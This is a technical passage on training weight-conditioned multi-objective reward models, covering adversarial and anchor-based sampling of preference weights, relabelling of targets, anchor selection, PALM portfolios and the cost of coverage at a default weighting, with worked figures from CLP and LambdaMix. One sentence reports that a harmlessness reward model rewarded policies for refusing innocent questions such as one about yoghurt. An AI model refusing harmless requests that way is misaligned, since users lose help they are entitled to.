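MAESTRO trains a policy, and what follows is a derivation of how the idea would carry over to a reward model, not a published method. The natural objective is

min over θ, max over α, of E[ ℓ(θ; w) ], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α₁, …, αₙ).

The adversary now searches for vectors with a high comparison loss. The results Rⱼ become losses, and the sign of the exponent changes, so the update multiplies αᵢ by e^(+ηgᵢ).

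Training a reward model requires no text generation, because the comparisons already exist. Losses at different vectors are on the same scale, which removes the main reason for the rank-based score. The program can also compute the loss at every drawn vector on the same batch of pairs, relabelling the pairs for each vector. MAESTRO compares responses to eight different prompts, so a low result may reflect a hard prompt rather than a hard vector. Reusing the same pairs removes that source of noise.

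The serious difficulty is that a high loss doesn't always mean the model has something to learn. Suppose annotators label 10% of helpfulness comparisons and 30% of harmlessness comparisons wrongly, at random. Even a perfect model then has an average loss of 0.33 when only helpfulness counts and 0.61 when only harmlessness counts, because it cannot predict which labels are wrong. If the actual model's losses are 0.40 and 0.62, the adversary shifts training towards harmlessness, where the model can improve by only 0.01, and away from helpfulness, where it could improve by 0.07. With enough repetition, the model may start to memorise the wrong labels, which lowers the training loss but makes its scores worse.

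Some of this loss remains even when every label is correct. With one loss per objective, a pair with opposite labels has a minimum loss of zero at either corner and 0.69 at equal weights. The adversary would tend to choose weights near the centre simply because conflicting pairs have uncertain targets there.

The remedy is to subtract the lowest possible loss and have the adversary target the excess. This is easy when a program computes the target as a probability, because the lowest loss is then the entropy of that probability. With human labels, the lowest loss has to be estimated. Several annotators could label the same sample of pairs to measure how often they disagree, or a developer could train specialist models at a few weight vectors and use their losses as a reference. Measuring the loss on held-out comparisons would also stop the adversary from rewarding memorisation.

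Hard labels computed from weighted scores raise a different problem. They contain no random disagreement, so the lowest possible loss is zero at every weight vector. But the loss will be highest at vectors where many pairs are nearly tied, and where a small error in the source rewards can therefore flip many labels. The adversary would then concentrate training on the least reliable labels in the dataset. Soft targets avoid this because a nearly tied pair gets a target close to 0.5 whichever option scores higher.

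Subtracting the lowest loss cannot remove systematic errors in the labels. Lee and colleagues found that one harmlessness reward model rewarded policies for refusing innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yoghurt, while a second penalised the same refusals. A weight-conditioned reward model could learn the first model's mistake perfectly. The excess loss would then fall to zero, and nothing in the adversary's signal would show that the labels were wrong.

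A developer can also limit the damage from a misled adversary by always drawing some of the vectors uniformly. If 30% of the vectors come from the uniform distribution, every region gets at least 30% of the training it would get under uniform sampling, whatever the adversary selects.

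## Sampling around chosen anchors

If a product has a default setting of (0.7, 0.3) and lets users adjust it only slightly, its developers have little reason to train a reward model over the whole simplex. They can make the default an anchor and draw most of the training vectors near it.

The published experiments on this idea use agents that act in games and simulated rooms. Their networks estimate future reward, so they are closer to reward models than to text-writing policies, but they don't learn from comparisons. The numbers for draws and anchors below are illustrative.

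### Drawing neighbours of an anchor

One method adds Gaussian noise to each weight of the anchor a:

z = a + σξ, with every entry of ξ drawn from a standard normal distribution.

The noisy weights no longer sum to 1 and some may be negative, so the program replaces z with the nearest point on the simplex. For two objectives, this means subtracting half of the sum's excess over 1 from each weight, then clipping the results to between 0 and 1. For example, the draw (0.78, 0.28) sums to 1.06 and becomes (0.75, 0.25). This projection removes some of the noise, so with σ = 0.1 the helpfulness weight has a standard deviation of about 0.071.

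A Dirichlet distribution centred on the anchor needs no projection:

w ~ Dirichlet(κa₁, …, κaₙ).

The average draw is a, and the total concentration κ sets how tightly the draws cluster. The standard deviation of weight i is

√( aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) / (κ + 1) ).

For the anchor (0.7, 0.3) and κ = 50, the parameters are 35 and 15 and the standard deviation is about 0.064. About 56% of the draws fall within an L1 distance of 0.1 of the anchor. Raising κ to about 320 increases that share to 95%.

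For the same κ, samples fall farther from the anchor on average when there are more objectives. With equal weights as the anchor, κ = 50 gives an average L1 distance from the anchor of about 0.11 with two objectives and 0.22 with five. A developer who adds objectives must raise κ to keep the region the same size.

The two methods also behave differently near an edge, where the Dirichlet distribution is the better default. At (0.95, 0.05), the Dirichlet draws with κ = 50 narrow to a standard deviation of 0.031. If the Gaussian's helpfulness weight keeps a standard deviation of 0.064, 22% of its draws overshoot the edge, and the projection moves them all to exactly (1, 0).

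### Anchors at corners

Neither method works well at a corner. A Dirichlet distribution centred on (1, 0) would need a parameter of zero, but its parameters must be positive. Replacing the zero with a small positive number moves the average draw away from the corner. With parameters 49 and 1, for instance, the average is (0.98, 0.02).

Gaussian noise added at a corner of the simplex often moves the weight vector outside it. With two objectives, half the draws project back onto the corner. With three objectives and narrow noise, a third of the draws project back onto the corner, half project onto an edge where one weight is zero, and a sixth have three positive weights.

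A simple alternative is to sample how much weight to remove from the corner's objective, for example as the absolute value of a Gaussian draw, and divide it at random among the other objectives. Every sampled vector is then a real neighbour of the corner. The average still lies inside the simplex rather than at the corner, because a corner has neighbours on only one side.

A developer can also move the anchor. Bone Soups, one of the policy methods in MAESTRO's comparison, does something similar. Lee and colleagues say it trains its policies at skewed vectors such as (β, 1 − β) rather than at the corners, and corrects for the skew when it merges them.

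### A fixed share for the exact anchor

A draw from a continuous distribution almost never hits the anchor exactly. If the anchor is the product's default, most users will ask for precisely that vector, so it makes sense to reserve some of the training for it. With a share ρ for the anchor, the loss becomes

ρ ℓ(θ; a) + (1 − ρ) E[ ℓ(θ; w) ], with w drawn from the neighbourhood.

With ρ = 0.3 and the Dirichlet distribution above, 69% of training uses weight vectors within an L1 distance of 0.1 of (0.7, 0.3). With several anchors, the program first picks an anchor, then either uses it exactly or draws a neighbour. This also works at corners, where the share of exact draws can be set separately from the width of the noise.

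Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) tested a related mixture in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their value network takes the weights as an input and estimates the future reward on each objective. The weights changed during training, as the prices of goods might. For each piece of experience, half the loss used the current weight vector and half used a random vector from earlier in training, with the target recomputed for each vector.

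One of their test problems was Minecart, in which an agent mines two ores while trying to save fuel. The table shows the average regret per episode, the weighted reward lost compared with the best policy. In the first setting the weights jumped every 50,000 steps, and in the second they drifted continuously towards new random values.

| Vectors used in the loss | Regret, rare jumps | Regret, constant drift |
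|---|---|---|
| Half current, half earlier | 0.253 | 0.222 |
| Current only | 0.347 | 0.221 |
| Random earlier vectors only | 0.288 | 0.278 |

Training only on the current preference vector did badly when that vector stayed fixed for a long time, because the network overfitted to it and lost what it had learned about other vectors. Training on the mixture avoided this. When the vector drifted constantly, training only on the current vector worked as well as the mixture, presumably because the drift also exposed the network to nearby vectors.

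The poor result for random vectors is weaker evidence about reward models than about game-playing agents. A game-playing agent collects its own data, so slow progress at the current vector also leaves it with less relevant experience. A reward model's comparisons usually exist before training, so the choice of weights does not affect them.

Abels and colleagues did not vary the half-and-half split. They suspect that the best split depends on the problem, and that the current vector matters more when the best policies for different weights are far apart.

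### Universal successor features

In *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) sample several vectors around each training vector. Their system builds on successor features, an earlier idea from *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* by Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016).

Suppose an agent walks around a room and picks up objects. At each step, a list of numbers φ, called the features, records what it collected. A task is a weight vector w that says how much each kind of object is worth, so the reward for a step is the weighted sum of its features. The successor features ψ of a policy are the expected totals of each feature from now on if the agent follows that policy. In these totals, features are multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay.

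The policy's value on any task is then the weighted sum of the components of ψ. If a policy can expect to collect 3 hats and 1 ball after discounting, its value is 2.4 at weights (0.7, 0.3) and 1.4 at (0.2, 0.8). The agent can calculate both values without learning anything new. So for a fixed policy, successor features resemble a reward model with one output per objective.

But the best policy also changes with the weights. Barreto and colleagues keep a library of policies, each trained for one task. Given a new task, the agent estimates the value of each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. They call this generalised policy improvement and prove that, when the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as any in the library.

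Borsa and colleagues replace the library with one network, ψ(s, a, z), where s is the situation, a is here an action, and z is a policy vector, which identifies a policy by the weights for which it is best. The policy's value on task w is the sum of the components of ψ(s, a, z), weighted by w. The vectors z and w can therefore differ, and the network can learn about policies that the agent has never followed.

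Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a training task w and let the agent act on it.
2. Draw several policy vectors z from a Gaussian centred on w.
3. For each z, compute a new target from the same experience and update the network.

In the main experiment, the room contained televisions, balls, hats and balloons. Each of the four training tasks rewarded one kind of object, so the training vectors were corners of the simplex. The weights did not have to lie on the simplex, though, so noise could make them negative and the program never had to project a sample back onto it. Each update used 30 policy vectors. This took little compute because the policy vector z entered the network after the layers that process the image.

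Borsa and colleagues tested the trained agent on new weight vectors, some with negative weights. They compared setting z to the new vector directly with applying generalised policy improvement to the four training vectors.

With narrow noise, setting z to the new vector worked less well than relying on the four training vectors, but with wider noise it improved considerably and almost matched that approach. The covariances were 0.1 and 0.5 times the identity matrix, which, read literally, means standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.71. Both are very wide for a simplex, where no weight can exceed 1. The comparison of widths averaged only three runs, but it supports the idea that a network is more reliable at new vectors when the vectors sampled during training reach them.

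A smaller experiment shows why vectors between the training tasks matter. A traveller can go straight to a place with excellent coffee or one with excellent food, or can explore, at a small loss of reward, to find places that offer both. One training task rewards only coffee and the other only food, so neither trained policy explores, and combining the two cannot find the places that offer both. When coffee and food each have a weight of 0.71, going straight to either place earns a reward of 0.71, while exploring and choosing the best mixed place earns about 0.93. A network trained on policy vectors drawn from the whole square between the two tasks came close to the best result.

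### The bound on a new task

Barreto and colleagues also prove how much reward an agent can lose on a new task w by using policies trained for w₁, …, wₖ. In their bound, the loss compared with the best policy for w is at most

2/(1 − γ) × ( φ_max × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + e ).

Here φ_max is the largest possible length of the feature vector at one step, the minimum is the distance to the nearest trained vector, and e is the largest error in the estimated values. The loss therefore grows with this distance and with e, and long horizons magnify both effects.

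If w and the features each have length at most 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). A distance of 0.1 with no approximation error then allows a loss of up to a fifth of that maximum. This is a worst case, and the loss may be zero if the same policy is best for both tasks.

Borsa and colleagues use a version of the bound to explain their choice of policy vectors. Using only the training vectors keeps the approximation error low but does not reduce the distance to the new task. Using the new vector itself makes that distance zero, but the network may estimate the corresponding policy badly. Adding the new vector to the training vectors sometimes made the agent worse, especially on tasks with negative weights, and they think approximation error is a likely reason.

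The distance term has a direct counterpart for reward models. If a model's margin at the anchor is within e of the weighted-margin target, reusing that margin at a neighbouring vector w gives an error of at most

e + ½ ‖w − a‖₁ · S,

where S is the spread of the pair's per-objective margins. This follows from the earlier limit on how far the weighted margin can move. It has no factor of 2/(1 − γ), because a reward model scores a finished response and does not choose a sequence of actions.

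Generalised policy improvement doesn't apply to reward models. An agent can safely choose the most promising of several policies because its goal is to maximise reward. A reward model is supposed to be accurate, and taking the highest of several anchors' scores would only bias it upwards.

Neither bound guarantees that a network will be accurate on a new input vector. The distance term applies when the system reuses something it learned at a trained vector. Any error in the network's own output at the new vector is approximation error, which is unknown until it is tested. Neighbourhood sampling tries to reduce that error by training the network on vectors near the anchors.

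*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sampling. It adds a second vector that describes how the environment responds to actions, and draws both vectors from a Gaussian around each training task. Its bound has extra terms for the mismatch between environments.

Training used four combinations of step cost and movement reliability in a small grid world, and testing used 620 combinations across the same range. The new model chose the best action in 93.6% of cases, compared with 86.7% for the 2018 design. A version trained with only one reliability value was accurate only near that value. For a reward model with three or more objectives, this suggests sampling nearby weight vectors in every direction from the anchor. Moving weight only between helpfulness and harmlessness may teach the model little about how to handle changes in the weight on humour.

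### Recomputing the target

Each sampled neighbouring vector needs a training target, which can be set in two ways. Relabelling recomputes the target for the sampled vector. The alternative keeps the anchor's target and changes only the input.

Relabelling is standard in work on agents. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, a 2023 survey, compares the double update of Abels and colleagues to hindsight experience replay, which reuses old experience as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal. Borsa and colleagues likewise compute a new target for every policy vector.

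Even when the noise is small, keeping the anchor's target trains the reward model to ignore small changes in the weights, which a weight-conditioned model must not do. Developers commonly use a similar method to make networks robust, adding noise to an input and leaving its label unchanged so that the network learns to ignore small changes in the input.

The earlier pair E and F illustrates the problem. Its weighted margin rises linearly from 0.047 at a helpfulness weight of 0.4 to 0.764 at a weight of 0.6. Suppose a developer uses those two weights as anchors equally often, adds Gaussian noise to the helpfulness weight, leaves each anchor's target unchanged, and trains with squared error.

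A draw at weight u could have come from either anchor. The best prediction under squared error is the average of the two targets, weighted by how likely each anchor is to have produced u:

m̂(u) = 0.047 × (1 − q) + 0.764 × q, where q = σ( 0.2(u − 0.5) / s² ).

σ is again the logistic function, and s is the standard deviation of the noise in the helpfulness weight. The table compares the result with the true margin.

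| Helpfulness weight | True margin | Learned, s = 0.1 | Learned, s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.311 | 0.060 | 0.047 |
| 0.40 (anchor) | 0.047 | 0.133 | 0.047 |
| 0.45 | 0.226 | 0.240 | 0.060 |
| 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 |

With the wider noise, the error is about 0.085 at the anchor, because some of the draws there come from the other anchor and carry its target. At 0.45 the error is 0.014. With the narrower noise, the error is almost zero at the anchor but 0.166 at 0.45. The learned margin in this case barely changes near each anchor and rises steeply midway between them. Between 0.45 and 0.55 it rises by 0.69, almost twice the true change of 0.36.

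Changing the width of the noise moves the error but doesn't remove it. The small error at 0.45 with the wider noise is partly luck, because the averaged curve happens to pass close to the true line there. Both widths fail outside the two anchors. At 0.30, the model still scores E above F, although F should score higher.

The usual comparison loss has the same problem, though it averages the two targets as probabilities instead of margins. With the wider noise, this lowers the error at the anchor from 0.085 to about 0.081.

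With relabelling, every draw at u has the target M(u), whichever anchor produced it. The best prediction is then the true margin at every weight vector the draws can reach, so the bias disappears if the network has enough capacity. The width of the noise only determines how much training each weight vector gets. A network with too little capacity may still trade accuracy at one weight vector for accuracy at another.

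Whether developers can relabel depends on their data:

- With separate labels for each objective, they only have to change the weights on the losses.
- With scores from existing reward models, a program can recompute the weighted total for each draw.
- With overall human judgements made under the anchor's weights, they cannot relabel, because the judgements don't show how much each objective contributed.

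In the last case, it is safest to use each judgement only at the weights the annotators saw, and to collect more judgements at other weights. If that costs too much, the developer can keep the noise narrow and accept that the target is off by up to half the L1 distance times S. With hard labels, the developer can safely keep the anchor's label for pairs whose label cannot flip within the region, but must estimate per-objective margins to find those pairs.

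### How many anchors

Using every point of an evenly spaced grid as an anchor quickly becomes impractical if each anchor needs its own human comparisons. With five objectives, a spacing of 0.1 would require 1,001 anchors. The number a reward model needs depends on how well it generalises between them.

If the model reuses the nearest anchor's margin, the anchors have to be close together. For the pair E and F, with a spread of 3.58, keeping the error below 0.05 everywhere between 0 and 1 takes 36 anchors. Halving the allowed error doubles the number of anchors needed with two objectives and roughly quadruples it with three.

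Interpolation needs far fewer anchors. Under the earlier bound, e + h²K/8, a smooth model's error between two anchors shrinks with the square of the distance h between them. With no error at the anchors and a curvature limit K of 8, as in the earlier toy example, six evenly spaced anchors keep the error below 0.05. Halving the allowed error then increases the number of gaps needed by only about 40%. If the score is exactly linear in w, anchors at the corners are enough, and the model is equivalent to one with separate outputs.

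For agents, Barreto and colleagues suggest covering the space of weights with balls around the trained vectors, and adding a new vector only when it is further than some threshold from the nearest trained one. This simple rule carries over well to reward models, but the threshold would be smaller where the margins have a larger spread or the model has more curvature.

Distance alone can overestimate how many policies a system needs, because one policy is often the best for a whole region of weights. In Minecart, which has three objectives, the triangle of weights has just seven regions, each with a different best policy. A convex coverage set is a set of policies that includes a best one for every weight vector.

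These sets can still be large, and their size often grows exponentially with the number of reward features, according to *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025). Alegre and colleagues reduce the number of policies needed with a second network that chooses a new weight vector at every step, switching between the trained policies. They prove that a set of policies no larger than the convex coverage set is then enough to behave optimally at every weight vector.

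Alegre and colleagues build that set one policy at a time. They start with a single vector, such as equal weights, and then examine the vectors where the preferred policy changes. They train a new policy for one of these vectors only if the existing policies can't be combined to solve its task, and stop when they find no more failures. A reward model can't switch weights halfway through scoring a response, but its developer can use the same search, adding anchors only where the current model fails.

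### Small portfolios of policies

Kim and colleagues bring this question to language models. Their method, PALM, looks for a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every preference vector. Let J_w(π) be the average weighted reward of policy π at w, minus any penalty for moving away from the original model, and let opt(w) be the highest value that any policy achieves. A portfolio meets the tolerances ε and δ if, for every w, it contains a policy with

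J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) opt(w) − δ.

PALM first builds a grid of weight vectors, using proportional steps of size μ down to a floor of α and then jumping to zero. Even spacing would be too coarse near the edges, as in the earlier example of (0.95, 0.05), while purely proportional steps would require infinitely many points as a weight approaches zero.

The second stage is a lazy search, which trains a new policy only when it can't show that an existing one is good enough. One of its tests relies on opt(w) being convex, which means the best value at a midpoint can't exceed the average of the best values at the two ends. Suppose the best policies at the two corners have outcomes (4, 3.5) and (3.5, 4). Ignoring the penalty, the best value at equal weights is at most 4, and both policies already achieve 3.75, so with a tolerance of 10% the search can skip equal weights. If the outcomes were (4, 1) and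 (1, 4), both policies would achieve only 2.5, and the search would train a new one.

Finally, PALM removes policies that the others make redundant. Kim and colleagues prove that the resulting portfolio has

ε ≤ 2μ and δ ≤ 3dαR + 2μF,

where d is the number of objectives, R is the largest total of absolute average rewards that any policy earns, and F is the largest penalty. The number of policies is at most

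d × ( 2 + (6/μ) log(1/α) )^(d−1).

The proof relies on a lemma that the best policy for one weight vector is nearly the best for any nearby vector. If training produces imperfect policies, their error adds to the tolerances.

The guarantee is loose. With μ = 0.1, α = 0.01 and no penalty, some policy earns at least 80% of the best weighted reward, less a small constant, but the limit on the portfolio's size is about 560 policies for two objectives and 232,000 for three. The portfolios in the experiments were far smaller. The table describes the largest that Kim and colleagues report for each task.

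| Task | Objectives | Grid vectors | Policies obtained | Final portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

On HelpSteer, the search avoided 99.92% of the full grid's training runs, but on the maths task it sometimes trained a policy for every grid vector. The HelpSteer portfolio used four objectives chosen from 19, and its performance fell only moderately when Kim and colleagues tested it on weights over all 19. Many of those rewards are correlated, so the drop may be larger for objectives that are less alike.

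PALM's portfolios generally came closer to the best weighted reward than evenly spaced or random portfolios of the same final size. PALM had an advantage in this comparison because it obtained more policies and then discarded some. But an evenly spaced grid still generally did worse than PALM when Kim and colleagues applied the same search and pruning to it, with a similar number of training runs.

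Even spacing can make one policy redundant. On one safety prompt, an evenly spaced portfolio of three, at (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), gave nearly identical responses at (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). PALM chose about (0.70, 0.30) as its third vector and got a clearly different response.

A reward model may need more anchors than these three to six. A policy can stay nearly optimal over a wide region because the same response remains the best, while the margin between that response and its rival changes throughout the region. A reward model also has to learn the reward functions, which a portfolio takes as given.

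The search is still a good template for choosing anchors, and it takes much less compute with a reward model. If the developer can relabel pairs, a program can score a held-out set at hundreds of candidate vectors without new training. It can then add an anchor where the error is largest, retrain and repeat. Near the edges, the spacing of the candidates should shrink in proportion to the smallest weights, as in PALM's grid.

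## What coverage costs at the anchors

Suppose most users of a product keep its default weights of (0.7, 0.3). Training the reward model over the surrounding region helps users who change them, but it may make the scores at the default worse than those of a model trained only for that vector.

### Anchor gap and coverage gain

Let θ be the parameters of the weight-conditioned model and θₐ those of a specialist for the anchor a. The anchor gap is the conditioned model's extra loss at the anchor:

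anchor gap = ℓ(θ; a) − ℓ(θₐ; a).

The coverage gain at a neighbouring vector w is the loss it saves there:

coverage gain = ℓ(θₐ; w) − ℓ(θ; w).

Both should be measured on held-out comparisons. The specialist doesn't take weights as input, so it gives a pair the same margin at w as at a, even if the correct margin has changed. For policies, weighted rewards replace the losses and the signs reverse, so a positive anchor gap still means the specialist is better.

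In an invented example, the specialist has a loss of 0.500 at the anchor and an average of 0.520 at the neighbours, while the conditioned model has 0.505 at both. Coverage therefore raises the loss by 0.005 at the anchor and lowers it by 0.015 at the neighbours, so it reduces the average loss over all requests if fewer than 75% of them use the exact anchor.

Close to the anchor, coverage can reduce the loss only slightly. By the earlier bound, if a specialist is perfect at a, its margin at w is off by at most ½‖w − a‖₁S, where S is the pair's spread. A margin error of δ raises the expected comparison loss by at most δ²/8, because the second derivative of the loss never exceeds 1/4. For the earlier pair E and F, coverage can therefore reduce the expected loss by at most 0.004 at an L1 distance of 0.1 and 0.14 at a distance of 0.6. In a narrow region, even a gap of 0.005 can cancel the entire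 reduction in average loss from coverage. The remaining reason to condition the model is that a specialist's scores stay the same when a user changes the weights.

The gap can also be negative, meaning the conditioned model beats the specialist. This shouldn't happen on the training data if the two networks have the same capacity at a and the specialist has reached its lowest possible loss. A negative gap therefore means that the conditioned model has more capacity, the specialist stopped short of its optimum, or the specialist overfitted and does worse on new comparisons. Only the last two explanations bear on whether training over many vectors helps.

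### Must coverage cost accuracy?

The argument that coverage must reduce accuracy at the anchors has three parts. A network has limited capacity, so what it uses for other vectors is unavailable at the anchor. Training steps at other vectors push the shared parameters in directions that do not suit the anchor. A fixed training budget also leaves fewer updates for each vector. With two objectives and uniform draws, only a tenth of the draws have a helpfulness weight within 0.05 of an interior anchor's.

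Covering the whole simplex takes little more capacity than specialising in a mixed preference vector. A specialist for (0.7, 0.3) already has to learn both helpfulness and harmlessness, because its target depends on both. A reward model with one output per objective learns the same two objectives and covers every weighting by taking a weighted sum of its outputs. At a corner of the simplex, however, a specialist needs less capacity because it can ignore every objective but one.

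How the weights enter the network also affects how much capacity coverage needs. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, compared several ways of conditioning policies that summarise news articles. Their method, CLP, keeps one copy of some of the network's parameters for each objective and averages the copies:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ.

The copies can include all the parameters, only the attention layers or only the final layer. A 60-million-parameter policy given the preference weights in its prompt behaved nearly the same whatever the weights were, but a 770-million-parameter one responded to them much better. Averaging full copies, or copies of the attention layers, worked at both sizes, and the attention copies performed about as well as the full ones with a fifth of the extra memory. So the smaller prompt-conditioned policy lacked capacity, which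 apparently did not limit the other two methods.

Conflict between gradients depends on how far apart the preference vectors are. For a pair of responses, the gradient of the expected comparison loss with respect to the margin is q − p, where q is the network's probability for E and p is the target. At helpfulness weights of 0.65 and 0.75, the weighted-margin targets for E and F are 0.72 and 0.79. If q starts at 0.5, it should rise at both weights, and the two gradients have opposite signs only once q lies between the targets. By then the network needs to have learned to use w, which lets it match both targets. At the corners the targets are 0.9 and 0.2, so the gradients conflict from the start. This illustrative calculation suggests that covering a neighbourhood causes much less conflict than covering the simplex.

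Counting updates within 0.05 of the anchor treats all the other updates as wasted, and they aren't. Take CLP's averaging and plain gradient descent. A step at w′ with gradient g and step size η changes copy i by −ηw′ᵢg, so the averaged parameters at the anchor move by

−η (a₁w′₁ + … + aₙw′ₙ) g.

A step at (0.6, 0.4) moves the parameters for the anchor (0.7, 0.3) 93% as far as a step at the anchor itself would with the same gradient. If the program draws weight vectors uniformly, the average for this anchor is 86%. The average is only 50% for the corner (1, 0), while at equal weights every draw gives 100%. Whether these movements help depends on whether the gradients agree, and optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps. Still, by this calculation, a conditioned model should fall behind specialists first at the corners and have the least trouble at equal weights.

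### Evidence for a cost

The idea of training one network on a family of losses predates its use in language models. In *You Only Train Once* (2020), Dosovitskiy and Djolonga proposed loss-conditional training, which replaces several networks, each trained on one weighting of the loss terms, with a single network trained on a distribution of weightings. Dosovitskiy's *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* (2020) describes an image compressor whose loss has one term for picture quality and another for file size. For each training example, the program draws the coefficients at random, gives them to the network and uses them to compute the loss. A user can choose the trade-off after training.

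*Training over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (Lieberman, Ravindran and colleagues, 2024) reports that the conditioned compressor's flexibility came with slightly worse performance than that of separately trained compressors. Image compression is very different from scoring text, but the compressor's training objective is the same expected loss that a weight-conditioned reward model minimises.

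In the CLP paper, Wang and colleagues trained language-model policies with three rewards, for overlap with a reference summary, factual consistency and general quality, and tested 13 weight vectors. At the three corners, where all the weight is on one reward, they compared CLP with specialist policies trained on that reward alone. The specialists beat both CLP and the policy with weights in its prompt at all three corners.

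At the other ten vectors, full CLP consistently beat rewarded soups, which average the three specialists' parameters. Wang and colleagues also prove that combining separately trained policies in this way can fail when the best policies for the individual rewards differ too much, and that training on intermediate weights is then necessary. The comparison shows a benefit from training between the corners, but it does not measure the anchor gap there, which would require comparing CLP with a specialist trained for, say, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

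Lee and colleagues report a finding from CLP that narrower sampling made prompt-conditioned policies easier to steer, which fits the argument about updates. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, the prompt-conditioned policy needed about 60,000 training steps before it responded to the weights, while full CLP responded after 10,000. Narrowing the distribution gives a policy that learns this slowly more training on each kind of request. However, steerability measures how far the outcomes spread as the weights change. A policy can be easy to steer and still perform worse than a specialist at the anchor, so the finding is only indirect evidence of an anchor gap.

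### Conditioned models that beat specialists

Lieberman and colleagues expected a similar penalty when they applied loss-conditional training to medical images, but found the reverse. One task was recognising melanoma when benign images outnumbered melanomas by 200 to 1. Developers usually handle such imbalance with special loss functions, whose settings affect how many melanomas the network catches and how many false alarms it raises. No single setting was best at every detection rate. For one loss, the best settings for catching half the melanomas differed from the best for catching 80% or 99%. A single network trained over a range of settings had higher precision than the fixed-loss networks at all eight detection rates tested, averaged over three runs.

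Part of that advantage may come from selection. For one of the losses, Lieberman and colleagues trained 16 fixed networks and 16 conditioned ones, but they could run each conditioned network at 20 settings, giving them 320 conditioned candidates to choose from. Sharing one network across settings is also easier in this task than in preference learning, because a melanoma keeps the same label under every setting, while the correct ranking of a conflicting pair changes with w.

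*Optimizing for ROC Curves on Class-Imbalanced Data* (Lieberman, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, suggests that the conditioned network performs better because training on one loss encourages overfitting to that loss. The group also trained 512 networks to tell cats from dogs with different loss settings. The area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking quality and is 0.5 at chance, ranged from 0.58 to 0.74, and the settings explained only 11% of the variance. If specialists vary this much for other reasons, an anchor gap measured against one specialist may reflect that training run more than coverage, so a developer should train several specialists with different random seeds.

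Results are similar for variational autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it. In *Multi-Rate VAE* (Bae et al., 2023), one network conditioned on the relative weight of compression and reconstruction was competitive with separately trained networks and often better.

The closest evidence on reward models, from the implicit ones discussed earlier, shows no clear loss in performance either. The conditioned models of Ren and colleagues and of Jang and colleagues matched or slightly outperformed their specialists, as MAESTRO did among policies. These comparisons mostly average over several vectors or conditions, so they could miss a gap at a particular anchor. Lee and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best weighted reward at every vector is approximately Pareto optimal wherever all the weights are positive. The proof assumes that the policy comes this close and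 does not show that a real network can.

### LambdaMix at equal weights

LambdaMix, which Karouzos and Aletras published in November 2026, allows a direct comparison at a single anchor. The policy mixes one low-rank adapter per objective according to the preference weights. At each training step, it writes eight responses to a prompt under one preference vector, and the program scores every response on both objectives. The program then standardises each objective's scores within the group, adds them using the same weights, and trains the adapters to favour responses with high totals.

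Karouzos and Aletras tested the method on three tasks: answering potentially harmful questions, solving maths problems under constraints such as a word limit, and rewriting comments to hide personal attributes while keeping the wording. For comparison, they trained two sets of five specialists, with one specialist in each set at first-objective weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. One set used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares responses within a group. The other used GDPO, a variant that standardises each reward separately, as LambdaMix does.

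On the first task with Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix at equal weights scored 5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness, while the stronger specialist scored 5.040 and 7.747. The average weighted reward was therefore 7.04 for LambdaMix and 6.39 for the specialist, an anchor gap (specialist minus LambdaMix) of −0.64.

LambdaMix at equal weights beat all ten specialists on both scores, including those trained only for helpfulness or only for harmlessness. A policy trained to convergence on helpfulness alone should be the most helpful of all. These specialists were evidently still well short of their optimum after 500 updates, so the negative gap reflects how quickly the methods learn as well as how good they can become.

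#### Is the comparison fair?

LambdaMix had the harder task by most measures. Its single run used 32,000 generated responses, the same number as each specialist's run, so a set of five specialists used five times as many. It cycled through four training vectors, including equal weights, so only about a quarter of its updates used the exact vector tested. However, it had two rank-8 adapters with 13.2 million parameters in total, while each specialist had one adapter with 6.6 million.

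A control from the component tests removes that difference. Karouzos and Aletras kept LambdaMix's two adapters and training budget but fixed both the mixture and the objective weights at (0.5, 0.5). The result is a specialist with the same architecture. They report its hypervolume and the range of its scores over 11 mixtures, which imply a lower limit on its reward.

Hypervolume is measured from (0, 0) after each score r is rescaled to (r + 9)/18. It cannot exceed the product of the two highest rescaled scores, so a hypervolume of 0.8203 means those scores total at least 2√0.8203, or 1.811. In the original units, the best helpfulness and harmlessness scores total at least 14.61. Helpfulness varied by only 0.117 across the mixtures and harmlessness by 0.169, so the two scores total at least 14.32 at every mixture. At equal weights, the weighted reward is half the total, or at least 7.16.

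| Policy at equal weights | Adapters | Updates at exactly equal weights | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger specialist | 1 | 500 | 6.39 |
| LambdaMix design, weights fixed | 2 | 500 | at least 7.16 |
| LambdaMix | 2 | about 125 | 7.04 |

The figure for the control is derived from the published numbers and is not itself a published result. Compared with a specialist of the same design, LambdaMix has a positive anchor gap of at least 0.12, so its advantage over the ordinary specialist seems to come from the second adapter and the way the two adapters learn together. Training over many preference vectors did not produce that advantage. A gap of 0.12 may still be within the variation between runs, and it is small for a policy that spent three quarters of its updates on other vectors and can serve users across the simplex. Equal weights is also the anchor where sharing should be easiest,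 according to the calculation for averaged parameters.

#### Varying the mixture and the weights separately

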